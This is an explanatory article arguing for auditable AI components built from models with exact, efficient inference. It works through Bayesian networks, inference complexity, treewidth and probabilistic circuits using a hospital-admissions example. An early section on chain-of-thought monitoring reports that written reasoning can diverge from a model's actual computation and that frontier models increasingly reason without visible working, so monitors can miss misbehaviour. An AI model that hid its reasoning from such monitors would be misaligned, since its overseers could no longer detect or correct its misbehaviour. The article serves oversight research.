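# Restricting AI components to exact, efficient inference so that their reasoning can be audited

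## Auditing a system by asking it exact questions

Exact inference means computing a probability, or another answer determined by a probabilistic model, without sampling or approximation. No known method does this quickly in the worst case for most kinds of model in use today, including neural networks, but it is quick for a few restricted kinds. One proposal in trustworthy machine learning is to build parts of an AI system from those restricted kinds so that an inspector can ask those parts precise questions and get exact answers. Such a part might decide whether to admit a patient or grant a loan, while ordinary neural networks handle the rest of the system's work.

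People who deploy automated decisions would like to guarantee their answers to questions about a system's fairness or robustness. Choi (2023), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Learning for Trustworthy AI*, argues that this takes models that fit complicated real distributions closely, permit exact, efficient inference, and can handle questions nobody foresaw when building them. Close fit and efficient exact inference are hard to achieve together, and most research in this area is about how to trade one off against the other.

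### What an audit query is

An audit query is a precisely stated question about a model's behaviour, such as whether any input of a given kind gets a given output, or how often. "Does the admissions component ever admit a patient whose test is negative?" and "What fraction of patients does it admit?" are audit queries. Both have definite answers that follow from the numbers in the model, whether or not anyone can compute them in reasonable time. "Is the admissions component safe?" is too vague to be an audit query. "Audit" often has a looser sense. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses it for any examination of a model for worrying tendencies before release.

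Inspectors of current systems mostly rely on other methods. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second model can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend more work on this practice but call it imperfect, since some misbehaviour goes unnoticed, and possibly fragile, since developers' choices may weaken it. The written reasoning is an output of the model and need not match the computation that produced the answer. A model may also write no reasoning at all. AISI's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it. According to a Chinese news story on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems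 without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the problems solved by models AISI had tested before.

Testing is the other standard method. The tester feeds in a sample of inputs and records the outputs. This works on any system and needs no view of the inside, but it does badly with rare behaviour. If a component fails on one input in a million, ten thousand random tests will miss the fault about 99 times in 100. If every test passes, the tester can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. To prove by testing alone that a component never fails, the tester has to try every input, and a component with 40 yes/no inputs has about 1.1 trillion possible combinations. An exact answer to an audit query covers all of them, because it is calculated from the model's structure and parameters.

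### A small example, and the vocabulary it needs

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a component helps a hospital decide whom to admit. A patient has an infection (I = 1) with probability 0.1. Fever (F = 1) occurs with probability 0.8 in infected patients and 0.2 in uninfected patients. A test is positive (T = 1) with probability 0.9 in infected patients and 0.1 in uninfected patients. Fever and test result are independent given infection status. The component computes the probability of infection from whatever readings it has and admits the patient if that probability is at least 0.5.

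A joint distribution gives a probability to every complete combination of values. Three yes/no variables have eight combinations, and the probability of each is the product of three of the numbers above.

| Infection | Fever | Test | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.018 |
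| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.162 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.072 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.648 |

A Bayesian network is a compact way to write such a distribution. It is a directed graph with no cycles and one node per variable. Each node has a table of its variable's probabilities given the values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Here the arrows run from I to F and from I to T, and the joint distribution is P(I) × P(F given I) × P(T given I). The saving is small for three variables but grows quickly. Ten yes/no variables have 1,024 combinations of values, while a network in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 80 table entries.

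A marginal is the probability of values for some variables, with all the others summed out. To get the probability of a positive test, add the four rows in which T = 1:

P(T=1) = 0.072 + 0.018 + 0.018 + 0.072 = 0.18.

A conditional probability is a ratio of two marginals: the probability that two things hold together, divided by the probability of the one already known. For a patient with a fever and a positive test,

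P(I=1 given F=1, T=1) = 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 0.8.

Without the fever, the same positive test gives

P(I=1 given F=0, T=1) = 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.072) = 0.2.

If nobody took the patient's temperature, fever has to be summed out:

P(I=1 given T=1) = (0.072 + 0.018) / 0.18 = 0.5.

When the test is negative, the probability of infection is about 0.05 with a fever and 0.003 without. So when the component has both readings, it admits the patient only if both are positive. When it has a positive test and no temperature reading, the probability equals the threshold and it admits the patient. These calculations are enough to answer the two audit queries above. The component never admits a patient with a negative test, and with both readings always available it admits 0.072 + 0.018 = 9% of patients.

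A MAP (maximum a posteriori) query finds the most probable assignment to a set of variables given some evidence. If the only evidence is a fever, the most probable combination of the other two variables is no infection and a negative test, with probability 0.162 / 0.26, or about 0.62. *Probabilistic Circuits* (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of finding which combination of roads is most likely to jam on a Monday at nine. Picking the most likely state of each road separately can give a different, less probable combination.

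Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, points out that probabilistic reasoning reduces to two operations, summing out what is unknown and conditioning on what is known. Peharz also explains why an ordinary neural classifier cannot replace the joint distribution. A network trained to predict infection from fever and test result learns only P(I given F, T). It does not determine how likely a fever is given a positive test, or how common fever is, so an auditor cannot calculate from the network alone what fraction of patients it will admit. Many neural generative models do represent the whole joint distribution, but inference in them is generally hard.

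### Why exact answers are expensive in general

Adding up rows of a table works for three variables, but with 30 yes/no variables the table has more than a billion rows, and each further variable doubles it. For this reason, Peharz calls probabilistic inference a "computational nightmare", even though its two rules are simple. A network with small tables sometimes allows a short calculation, but often it does not. Explaining why requires three notions from complexity theory.

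An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. Comparing every pair of patients on a list takes polynomial time, since doubling the list takes about four times the work. Checking every subset of the patients does not, because each additional patient doubles the work. Vergari and colleagues call a class of queries tractable on a family of models if an algorithm can compute every such query exactly, on every model in the family, in time polynomial in the size of the model. Because the limit depends on the size of the model, even a complete joint table is tractable for marginals, which take one pass over its rows, but a table with a billion rows is too large to be practical. A tractable family is therefore useful only if its models can also stay small while representing the distributions people care about.

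NP is the class of yes/no problems in which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. For example, finding a hospital rota that respects everybody's constraints may take a long search, but checking a finished one is easy. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists.

The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as counting the valid rotas. Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. Suppose every shift needs at least one person from a list of those qualified for it. The hospital can cover every shift by calling everyone in, but counting all the crews that would cover them is hard. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting solutions is intractable for formulas of this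 type, which contain no negations, and also for Horn formulas, a restricted kind of if-then rule for which finding a solution takes only linear time.

Bayesian networks have both kinds of difficulty, because a network can encode a logical formula. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois illustrate this with the formula (X or Y or Z) and (X or not-Y or not-Z) and (X or W or Y). The network has one node for each of the four variables, one node for each bracket, with a table that represents "or", and a few more nodes that join the brackets with "and". If each variable is true with probability one half, the marginal probability that the final node is true is 11/16, because the formula holds for 11 of the 16 possible assignments. Computing that marginal shows whether the formula has a solution, because the marginal is above zero only if one exists, and multiplying it by 16 gives the number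 of solutions. Every table in the network is small. A fast exact method for all Bayesian networks would therefore solve every problem of this form, including formulas with thousands of variables.

Huggins (2013) recounts in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that Gregory Cooper used an encoding of this kind in 1990 to prove that exact inference in general Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Roth's work, published in full in 1996, established that the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula. Shimony (1994) showed in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* that MAP queries are also hard, even under various restrictions on the shape of the graph.

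Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximate inference is intractable in general if its accuracy must be guaranteed. Unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a conditional probability to within a fixed error smaller than one half. Always answering 0.5, without looking at the network, already guarantees an error of at most one half. Huggins explains that algorithms that use random numbers face the same limit unless a further assumption, which theorists also find implausible, is true. For relative error, Vergari and colleagues cite Roth's result that it is NP-hard to come within a factor of 2 to the power n^(1−ε), where n measures the size of the network and ε is any fixed positive number. When n is 100 and ε is one half, that factor is 1,024.

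Conditioning causes most of the difficulty. Plain simulation of a network estimates an unconditional marginal well enough, for example by drawing ten thousand imaginary patients and counting the positive tests. But audits tend to concern rare cases. If the question is about patients with a combination of symptoms that occurs once in a million, nearly every simulated patient lacks that combination and has to be discarded.

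Dagum and Luby also found a favourable case, in 1997. It depends on a ratio calculated for each value of each variable, which is the value's highest probability under any setting of the parents divided by its lowest. If the largest of these ratios is moderate, a randomised algorithm can approximate conditional probabilities in polynomial time with a guaranteed relative error. In the hospital example the largest ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which is small enough to meet this condition. In the network built from a logical formula it is infinite, because the tables contain zeros. Huggins concludes that the difficulty of inference comes from near-certainty. This is a problem for auditing, because the rules an auditor most wants to check, such as "never give this drug with that one", put zeros in the tables.

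Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) later argued, in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, that only one class of relaxation provably makes the problem easier, namely accepting an answer that is within a chosen factor of the truth with high probability. Even this result assumes a subroutine that solves NP problems on demand. For decisions that compare a probability with a threshold, as the admissions component does, they propose using a low and a high threshold and tolerating errors between them. This would work for a patient at 0.8, but the patient with a positive test and no temperature reading is at exactly 0.5 and would fall between the thresholds, where the answer could be wrong.

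These results concern the worst case over all networks, and a particular network can be easy, as the hospital example is. The proposal therefore admits only models whose structure rules out the hard cases. These include networks whose graphs are nearly trees (treewidth measures how nearly) and probabilistic circuits, which are graphs of sums and products under structural rules. Vergari and colleagues also argue for exactness even where a decent approximation exists, because errors accumulate when one approximate result feeds into the next, which they compare to flying blindfolded.

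### Three things to keep apart

An audit might deliver an exact answer about the model, a true statement about the world, or an explanation that a person can follow. Getting one of these does not guarantee the others, even in the hospital, though they are easy to confuse.

The figure of 0.8 for a patient with a fever and a positive test is an exact answer about the model. It follows from the five probabilities and the assumption of independence, so further testing will not change it.

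Whether 80% of such patients really are infected depends on whether those inputs are right. Suppose the probability of infection at this hospital is 0.02, not the 0.1 that the model assumes, and everything else is as stated. Then the true share is 0.0144 / 0.034, or about 42%. The component still computes exactly 0.8 and still admits these patients, though most of them have no infection. More generally, Choi notes that guarantees about fairness or robustness hold with respect to a distribution of the world in which the system operates, and that modelling this distribution is itself uncertain.

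An exact calculation can still be too large for a person to understand. A nurse can work out 0.072 divided by 0.09 by hand and see which assumption to question. When a circuit uses a million sums and products, its answer can be just as exact and a second program can verify it, but no doctor or patient could trace the calculation or give a reason for the result.

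## How the shape of a dependency graph sets the cost of inference

The probability of a positive test in the hospital example, 0.18, came from adding rows of the full joint table. A program can instead sum out one variable at a time, which gives the same figure without writing out the whole table. How much work this saves depends mostly on the network's graph, meaning which variables depend directly on which others.

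### Summing out one variable at a time

*Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2011) describes the standard method, variable elimination. The program starts with a pool of the network's probability tables. If there is evidence, it first sets every entry that contradicts the evidence to zero. To eliminate a variable, it removes from the pool every table that includes the variable, multiplies these tables together, sums the variable out of the product, and puts the result back. Once it has eliminated every variable, only numbers remain in the pool, and their product is the probability of the evidence.

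To find the probability of a positive test, the program can start by summing out fever. Only one table includes fever, and its entries add up to 1 for each infection status (0.8 + 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.8), so fever drops out. Summing out infection then gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Neither step requires a table over more than two variables.

The order affects how large the tables get. If the program starts with infection, it has to multiply all three tables into one table over all three variables. That table is small here, but if the infection had 20 possible symptoms instead of two, it would cover 21 variables and have about 2.1 million entries. Starting with the symptoms would never require a table with more than four entries.

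For some graphs, every order produces larger tables. Suppose the hospital adds two steps to its procedure. A nurse calls a doctor (C = 1) with probability 0.9 if the patient has a fever and 0.2 otherwise. The patient gets antibiotics (A = 1) exactly when the nurse has called a doctor and the test is positive. Infection now affects whether the patient gets antibiotics by two routes, one through fever and the call and the other through the test, and these form a loop.

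To find what fraction of patients get antibiotics, the program can eliminate infection first. It multiplies the three tables that mention infection into one with eight entries, then sums infection out. This leaves a table over fever and test result, with 0.09 for a fever and a positive test, 0.17 for a fever and a negative test, 0.09 for a positive test without fever, and 0.65 for neither. The original network had no table over both fever and test result, but the program needs one now because the two depend on each other once infection is summed out. The program next eliminates fever in the same way, using an eight-entry table over fever, call and test. The resulting entry for a call and a positive test is 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.099, so 9.9% of patients get antibiotics.

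The full joint table for these five variables has 32 rows, but elimination never needed more than eight entries at once. If antibiotics depended only on the call, there would be no loop, and four entries would be enough.

### Treewidth and the cost formula

All of this bookkeeping can be done on a graph before any probabilities are filled in. Adding a link between any two parents of the same child and dropping the arrowheads turns the network's graph into the moral graph (the name refers to "marrying" the parents). Two variables are linked in the moral graph exactly when some table includes both. In the five-variable example, the added link joins the call and the test, which are both parents of antibiotics.

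Eliminating a variable removes it from the moral graph and links all its remaining neighbours to one another. The table the program builds at that step covers the variable and those neighbours. The width of an elimination order is the largest number of neighbours any variable has when it is eliminated, and the treewidth of the network is the smallest width of any order. The five-variable network has treewidth 2.

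An equivalent definition of treewidth uses a tree decomposition, which sorts the variables into overlapping groups, called bags, and arranges the bags in a tree. Vaidyanathan and Szeider (2020), in *Turbocharging Treewidth-Bounded Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, require that every link of the graph lie inside at least one bag and that the bags containing any one variable form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of the graph is the smallest width of any decomposition. In the example, three bags in a row satisfy both conditions: infection, fever and test; fever, call and test; and call, test and antibiotics.

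The cost follows from counting tables. Suppose there are n variables with d values each, and the program uses an order of width w. The network starts with n tables, and each elimination creates one more, so at most 2n tables ever exist. Each of them enters exactly one product. No product covers more than w + 1 variables, so none has more than d^(w+1) entries. The total work is therefore at most a small constant times

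n × d^(w+1).

*New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks* (de Campos, 2010) derives the same bound from the bags of a tree decomposition. For yes/no variables, d is 2, and the largest table grows as follows.

| Treewidth | Entries in the largest table | Memory at 8 bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 32 bytes |
| 10 | 2,048 | 16 kilobytes |
| 20 | about 2.1 million | 17 megabytes |
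| 30 | about 2.1 billion | 17 gigabytes |
| 40 | about 2.2 trillion | 18 terabytes |

The tables also grow when variables can take more values. At treewidth 10 with five values per variable, the largest table has about 49 million entries. The number of variables matters much less, because the total number of entries grows only in proportion to it if treewidth stays fixed. A network of 1,000 yes/no variables with treewidth 10 needs roughly two million table entries in total, while its joint table would have 2^1000 rows, a 302-digit number.

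The formula is useful to an auditor because it bounds the amount of computation in advance. The bound holds for every marginal and every combination of evidence, whatever numbers the tables contain, so a designer who keeps the treewidth at 10 knows that no later question of this kind will take too much computation.

### Which graphs have small treewidth

Any tree has treewidth 1, including a chain of any length. Hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence with one hidden state per step, also have treewidth 1.

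A square grid with n variables on each side has treewidth n. Eliminating the variables column by column leaves a front of about n interdependent variables, and no other order does better. A 40 by 40 grid of yes/no variables therefore needs tables of about 2.2 trillion entries, although it has only 1,600 variables and each has at most four neighbours.

The grid also shows that limiting the number of parents of each variable does not keep treewidth low. Engineers usually try to make inference efficient this way, according to *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010). A directed grid has at most two parents per variable, but its treewidth equals the square root of its number of variables (Nie, Mauá and colleagues, 2014, *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth*). The table at each node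 is therefore small, but elimination can still produce large ones.

Some other sparse graphs are worse than grids. In an expander, each node has only a few links, but no small set of nodes separates the graph into large pieces. Chuzhoy (2016) notes in *Improved Bounds for the Excluded Grid Theorem* that an expander's treewidth grows in proportion to its number of nodes. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) shows a similar problem in randomly generated Bayesian networks, which stop having bounded treewidth while their graphs are still sparse.

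A more natural case is a disease-symptom network for medical diagnosis, in which arrows run from each disease to the symptoms it can cause. Even if no arrows connect the diseases, the moral graph links any two that share a symptom. If there are 40 diseases and each pair shares a different symptom, the network has 780 shared symptoms, each with only two parents and an eight-entry table. But the moral graph links every disease to every other, so the treewidth is 39 and the largest table built during inference has about 1.1 trillion entries.

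These links reflect real dependence. If a patient has a cough that either of two diseases could explain, evidence for one disease makes the other less likely. An unchecked symptom creates no such dependence, because its table sums to 1 and drops out, as fever did above. A question about a patient with few recorded symptoms can therefore take little computation even in this network. The treewidth gives the upper bound on computation for a patient with a complete record.

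### Whether a better algorithm could avoid the cost

No inference algorithm, including variable elimination, can be fast in general on graphs of large treewidth, under assumptions that most complexity theorists accept. Kwisthout and colleagues proved this for some cases, and a second group proved it for others.

Kwisthout and colleagues assume the exponential time hypothesis, which is that deciding whether a formula like the one in the previous section has a solution takes, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Each bracket in such a formula joins three variables or their negations with "or". This assumption is stronger than assuming that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, because it also rules out running times between polynomial and exponential.

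Their proof starts from constraint satisfaction, the problem of assigning each variable a value so that certain pairs of variables take only permitted pairs of values. In a hospital rota, for example, the variables are shifts, the values are nurses, and each constraint lists which pairs of nurses may work a given pair of shifts. Dániel Marx had already shown, under the same hypothesis, that large treewidth makes this problem hard. Kwisthout and colleagues turn any such problem into a Bayesian network, much as the previous section's example did with a formula. Shifts replace the formula's variables, constraints replace its brackets, and the final "and" node has a probability above zero exactly when a valid rota exists.

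A single "and" node with every constraint as a parent would link all the constraints in the moral graph, which could greatly raise the treewidth. The construction instead adds small "and" nodes along a tree decomposition, which increases the treewidth by at most three.

The theorem concerns algorithms that accept any network and decide only whether a conditional probability is above zero. Let s be the size of the network and w its treewidth. If the hypothesis is true, no such algorithm runs in time f × s^g(w), where f may be any computable function of the graph and g(w) grows more slowly than w / log w. The exponent on s must therefore grow almost in proportion to w. In the proof, variables can have any number of values. Kwisthout and colleagues say that their result does not rule out fast algorithms on special kinds of graph, such as those with particular arrangements of arrows.

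Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, close most of that gap, and do so for yes/no variables. For any sequence of graphs of increasing treewidth, even the most convenient one, the worst-case time for exact inference grows faster than any polynomial in the treewidth, even if the algorithm is designed for those graphs. Their result applies to undirected models, in which tables attach to links instead of to children and parents.

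The proof of hardness embeds a hard problem in a grid, and the grid in whichever graph the designer has chosen. It originally needed two assumptions. The first is a somewhat stronger version of the usual belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, namely that they would have none even with a hint that depends only on the length of the input. The second was a conjecture in graph theory that every graph of large treewidth contains a large grid, and that the treewidth needed grows only polynomially with the grid's side. A graph "contains" a grid if deleting nodes and links, and merging linked nodes, can turn the graph into the grid. Chekuri and Chuzhoy (2013) proved the conjecture in *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem*, so only the first assumption remains.

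For yes/no variables, the lower bound this proves is still far below the running time of elimination. *Towards Tight(er) Bounds for the Excluded Grid Theorem* (Chuzhoy and Tan, 2019) shows that a treewidth of about g^9, times logarithmic factors, guarantees a g by g grid. Putting that into the formula of Chandrasekaran and colleagues, and assuming the exponential time hypothesis, gives a lower bound exponential in roughly the eighteenth root of the treewidth, while elimination takes time exponential in the treewidth itself. An algorithm much faster than elimination could therefore exist for some graphs, though not one that runs in polynomial time.

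Both theorems are about the worst possible tables for a given graph, and a particular network can have much easier ones. Suppose a hospital's records hold the same test result in 40 fields, and the graph links every field to every other. The treewidth is 39, but only two combinations are possible because the fields are always equal. Similarly, if 40 diseases are all linked but no patient can have two of them at once, only 41 of about 1.1 trillion combinations are possible. A program that stores only the possible combinations can answer questions about either network quickly, while ordinary elimination would fill enormous tables mostly with zeros. Probabilistic circuits, the subject of the next section, can exploit this kind of structure.

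However, zeros and equalities do not guarantee an easy problem. The rota construction consists largely of tables of zeros and ones, and the grid proof merges two nodes with a table that forces them to be equal. A small treewidth guarantees efficient inference, but if the treewidth is large, one has to examine the tables to tell how much computation inference needs.

### Finding a good elimination order

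To use the guarantee, a designer needs an order of small width, and finding the best one is NP-hard. In the 1990s, Hans Bodlaender found an algorithm that, for any fixed width, runs in time proportional to the number of variables. *A Single-Exponential Time 2-Approximation Algorithm for Treewidth* (2021) gives the running time's dependence on the width k as 2 to the power of a constant times k³. At width 10, k³ is 1,000. Nie and colleagues regard such algorithms as mostly theoretical.

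Accepting a width of up to about twice the optimum makes the search easier. *Optimized 2-Approximation of Treewidth* (2024) reduces the main factor to 81^k, which is still about 10^19 at width 10 in the worst case. The approximation also adds computation later, since using an order of width 20 instead of 10 raises the largest table from 2,048 entries to 2.1 million.

Treewidth is easier to find in practice than these bounds suggest. *Fast and Practical Single-Exponential Algorithms for Branchwidth* (2026) reports that an algorithm by Hisao Tamaki finds the exact treewidth of moderate-sized graphs within a practical time limit. Programs also use quick rules such as min-fill, which at each step eliminates the variable whose removal adds the fewest new links. An auditor does not need the exact treewidth. For example, with an elimination order of width 12, inference on yes/no variables needs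 no table above 8,192 entries, and anyone can confirm the width by working through the eliminations on the graph.

### Queries that stay hard at small treewidth

The cost formula covers both marginals and MAP queries for the most probable joint values of all the unobserved variables. For these MAP queries, the program maximises over each variable instead of summing. If a MAP query concerns only some of the unobserved variables, the program must sum out the others before it maximises.

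The hospital's patients with positive tests show why. Summing over infection gives 0.072 + 0.018 = 0.09 for those with a fever and the same for those without, so the two fever states are equally probable. If we instead take the maximum over fever first, separately for infected and uninfected patients, and then add, we get 0.072 + 0.072 = 0.144, which is not the probability of either state.

This restriction on the order can greatly increase the computation needed. Park and Darwiche describe a chain of variables in which each variable also has one parent outside the chain. If the variables have no other parents, the graph has treewidth 2. But if the query asks for the most probable values of all the outside parents, given the last variable in the chain, the program has to sum out the chain first, which produces a single table over all the outside parents. With 40 of them, the table has at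 least 1.1 trillion entries.

They also measured the effect on 100 random networks of 100 variables each. Without the restriction, the orders they found had widths between 11 and 18. When the query asked about 25 of the variables, the widths rose to between 22 and 34, so computers of the time could not handle many of the networks.

A different algorithm would not remove the problem. Park and Darwiche proved that the yes/no version of the query, whether some assignment exceeds a given probability, is NP-complete even on polytrees, which are networks without loops. Their proof used variables with many values, but de Campos proved that the query is NP-hard even on polytrees of binary variables with at most two parents each. The query is also NP-hard on trees shaped like hidden Markov models, which have treewidth 1, with at most five values per variable.

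The polytree proof starts from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. De Campos rescales the numbers to add up to 2 and represents each number v by a probability of 2^(−v). Multiplying the probabilities for a chosen group of numbers gives a product t, which equals one half exactly when the group adds up to 1. The network makes the probability of choosing each group proportional to t × (1 − t), which is largest when t is one half. (The actual proof also deals with rounding.) An algorithm that always found the most probable assignment would therefore find an equal split whenever one exists.

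An auditor who can accept a near-optimal answer can use an algorithm by de Campos if both the treewidth and the number of values per variable are bounded. The algorithm comes within any chosen percentage of the highest probability, in time polynomial in the size of the network and in the inverse of that percentage. *Almost No News on the Complexity of MAP in Bayesian Networks* (de Campos, 2020) also reports experiments which suggest that finding an exact answer may be tractable on trees of yes/no variables.

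### Learning a network with bounded treewidth

A designer can draw a small network by hand, but larger ones are usually learned from data. A learning program scores each possible set of parents for each variable by how well those parents predict it, and looks for the network with the highest total score. It cannot choose the best parents for each variable separately, because the combined choices might create a directed cycle or exceed the treewidth limit.

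With a treewidth limit of 1, Chow and Liu's fast method finds the best tree. Janne Korhonen and Pekka Parviainen showed that finding the best graph is NP-hard for every larger limit. They also gave an exact algorithm whose running time grows roughly as 3^n for n variables. Without a treewidth limit, the best guaranteed time grows as 2^n, so exact learning takes longer under the restriction that makes inference efficient.

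In tests by Nie and colleagues, that algorithm took 131 minutes on a data set of nine variables with a treewidth limit of 5, and could not handle more than about a dozen variables. Their own exact method, which passes the problem to a standard optimisation program, took less than a second on the same data set but found no reasonable solution for 100 variables. For data sets of that size, they randomly sampled graphs of the permitted treewidth and searched for a good network inside each one. This produced networks in ten minutes, without a guarantee that they were the best.

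Later heuristic methods reached thousands of variables. Vaidyanathan and Szeider started with a network found by a heuristic and repeatedly used exact search to improve parts of it with at most ten variables each. They tested this on data sets of up to 4,000 variables, with treewidth limits of 2, 5 and 8. Within an hour the method found a clearly better-scoring network in 95% of cases at limit 2, 79% at limit 5 and 78% at limit 8, so the heuristics alone had usually stopped well short of the best network. Exact inference on these networks takes little computation, since a limit of 8 means at most 512 entries per table for yes/no variables. But its answers depend on which network the search found, and at this scale nobody knows how much better the best permitted network would fit the data.

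## Circuits whose structure guarantees exact answers

Treewidth depends only on a network's graph, so it overstates the difficulty of a network such as the one with 40 copies of the same test result. A probabilistic circuit avoids this problem by describing the calculation itself, as a graph of additions and multiplications whose final value is a probability. The number of edges in the circuit determines how long one pass takes, and a few structural rules determine which queries that pass answers correctly.

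### Input, product and sum nodes

Input nodes hold simple distributions, usually over one variable, such as the probability of a fever or a bell curve for body temperature. Product nodes multiply their inputs. Sum nodes multiply each input by a nonnegative weight and add the results. The graph has no cycles, and its last node, the root, gives the probability of the whole assignment. A node's scope is the set of variables in the input nodes beneath it.

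In the hospital example, the distribution over infection (I), fever (F) and test result (T) becomes a sum over two products, one for infected patients and one for uninfected patients:

```
sum
 ├─ 0.1 ── product
 │          ├─ [I = 1]
 │          ├─ fever: 0.8 if F = 1, 0.2 if F = 0
 │          └─ test:  0.9 if T = 1, 0.1 if T = 0
 └─ 0.9 ── product
            ├─ [I = 0]
            ├─ fever: 0.2 if F = 1, 0.8 if F = 0
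            └─ test:  0.1 if T = 1, 0.9 if T = 0
```

The node [I = 1] has the value 1 for an infected patient and 0 for anyone else. For an infected patient with a fever and a positive test, the upper product is 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the lower one is 0, so the root is 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072, as in the joint table.

Fever and test result are independent within each product, but not in the circuit as a whole. Overall, 26% of patients have a fever and 18% have a positive test. If the two were independent, 4.7% would have both, but the circuit gives 9%. The dependence comes from mixing two groups of patients. Peharz describes circuits in general as hierarchical mixtures, in which every node is a distribution over its scope.

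Stacking nodes saves a lot of space. A circuit that multiplies together 20 copies of the one above, each over its own three variables, has 180 edges. Writing the same distribution as a single sum over products would take 2^20 products, or about a million.

### Marginals in one upward pass

To find the probability of a positive test, a program sets every infection and fever input to 1, sets the test inputs to their values for T = 1, and works upwards. The products are 1 × 1 × 0.9 and 1 × 1 × 0.1, and the root is

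0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

This matches the joint table. The pass uses each of the circuit's eight edges once, and in general its running time is proportional to the number of edges.

The method relies on the circuit being decomposable and smooth. A circuit is decomposable if the inputs of every product share no variables, and smooth if the inputs of every sum cover the same variables. The circuit here has both properties, since each product combines one node for infection, one for fever and one for the test, and both products cover all three variables.

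The proof moves the summation from the root down to the input nodes. At a sum node with inputs N₁ and N₂ and weights a and b, summing out a variable z gives

Σ_z [a N₁(z) + b N₂(z)] = a Σ_z N₁(z) + b Σ_z N₂(z).

At a product node whose inputs concern different variables y and z,

Σ_y Σ_z N₁(y) N₂(z) = [Σ_y N₁(y)] × [Σ_z N₂(z)].

Repeating these steps moves every summation down to an input node. An input distribution over one variable sums to 1, so the program can replace each of these summations with 1.

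The second equation can fail without decomposability. The product [T = 1] × [T = 0] is zero for every patient, but setting both inputs to 1 gives 1. The program matches the first equation only if the graph is smooth. If the product for uninfected patients had no fever node, the correct sum would count that product twice, once for each fever state, but the pass would count it once and return too low a figure. Vergari and colleagues prove that a graph lacking either property gives wrong marginals for some choice of weights and input distributions.

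The program can easily restore smoothness by multiplying the incomplete input by a node that has the value 1 for either fever state, and therefore 2 when fever is summed out. For discrete variables, this at worst roughly squares the size of the circuit. Decomposability is much harder to add afterwards. An auditor can check both properties by listing the scope of every node, without looking at any weights.

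A conditional probability is a ratio of two marginals, so it takes two passes. Alternatively, the program can build a new circuit for the patients of interest. Peharz shows that the graph stays the same and only the weights and input distributions change. Among patients with a positive test, the weights 0.1 and 0.9 both become 0.09 / 0.18, or one half, which agrees with the 0.5 probability of infection found earlier. Similar passes compute means, variances and covariances.

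### The most probable assignment

For a MAP query about all the unobserved variables, the program sets each unobserved input node to its highest value and replaces each sum node with the largest of its weighted inputs. With no evidence, the hospital circuit gives 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072 for infected patients and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648 for uninfected patients. The larger figure is the correct maximum probability, and tracing it back down the circuit gives the assignment of no infection, no fever and a negative test.

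This works because the circuit is deterministic, meaning that each sum has at most one non-zero input for any complete assignment. A patient is either infected or not, so one of the two products is always zero, and the sum equals the larger of its weighted inputs.

Suppose infection is hidden, so the circuit covers only fever and test result. Deleting the two infection nodes gives the right distribution, but both products are now non-zero for every patient. Taking maxima still returns 0.648 for no fever and a negative test. The true probability is 0.648 + 0.002 = 0.65, because a few infected patients also have no fever and test negative.

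Here the method finds the right assignment but the wrong probability. With other numbers, it can get the assignment wrong too. Suppose 40% of patients have a disease that never causes fever, and the other 60% are split evenly between two diseases that always do. The program would compare 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and choose "no fever", although 60% of patients have a fever.

Vergari and colleagues prove that taking maxima gives the right answer for every choice of weights only if the circuit is deterministic. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) lists maximisation without determinism as NP-complete, so no other algorithm is known to solve the problem efficiently in general.

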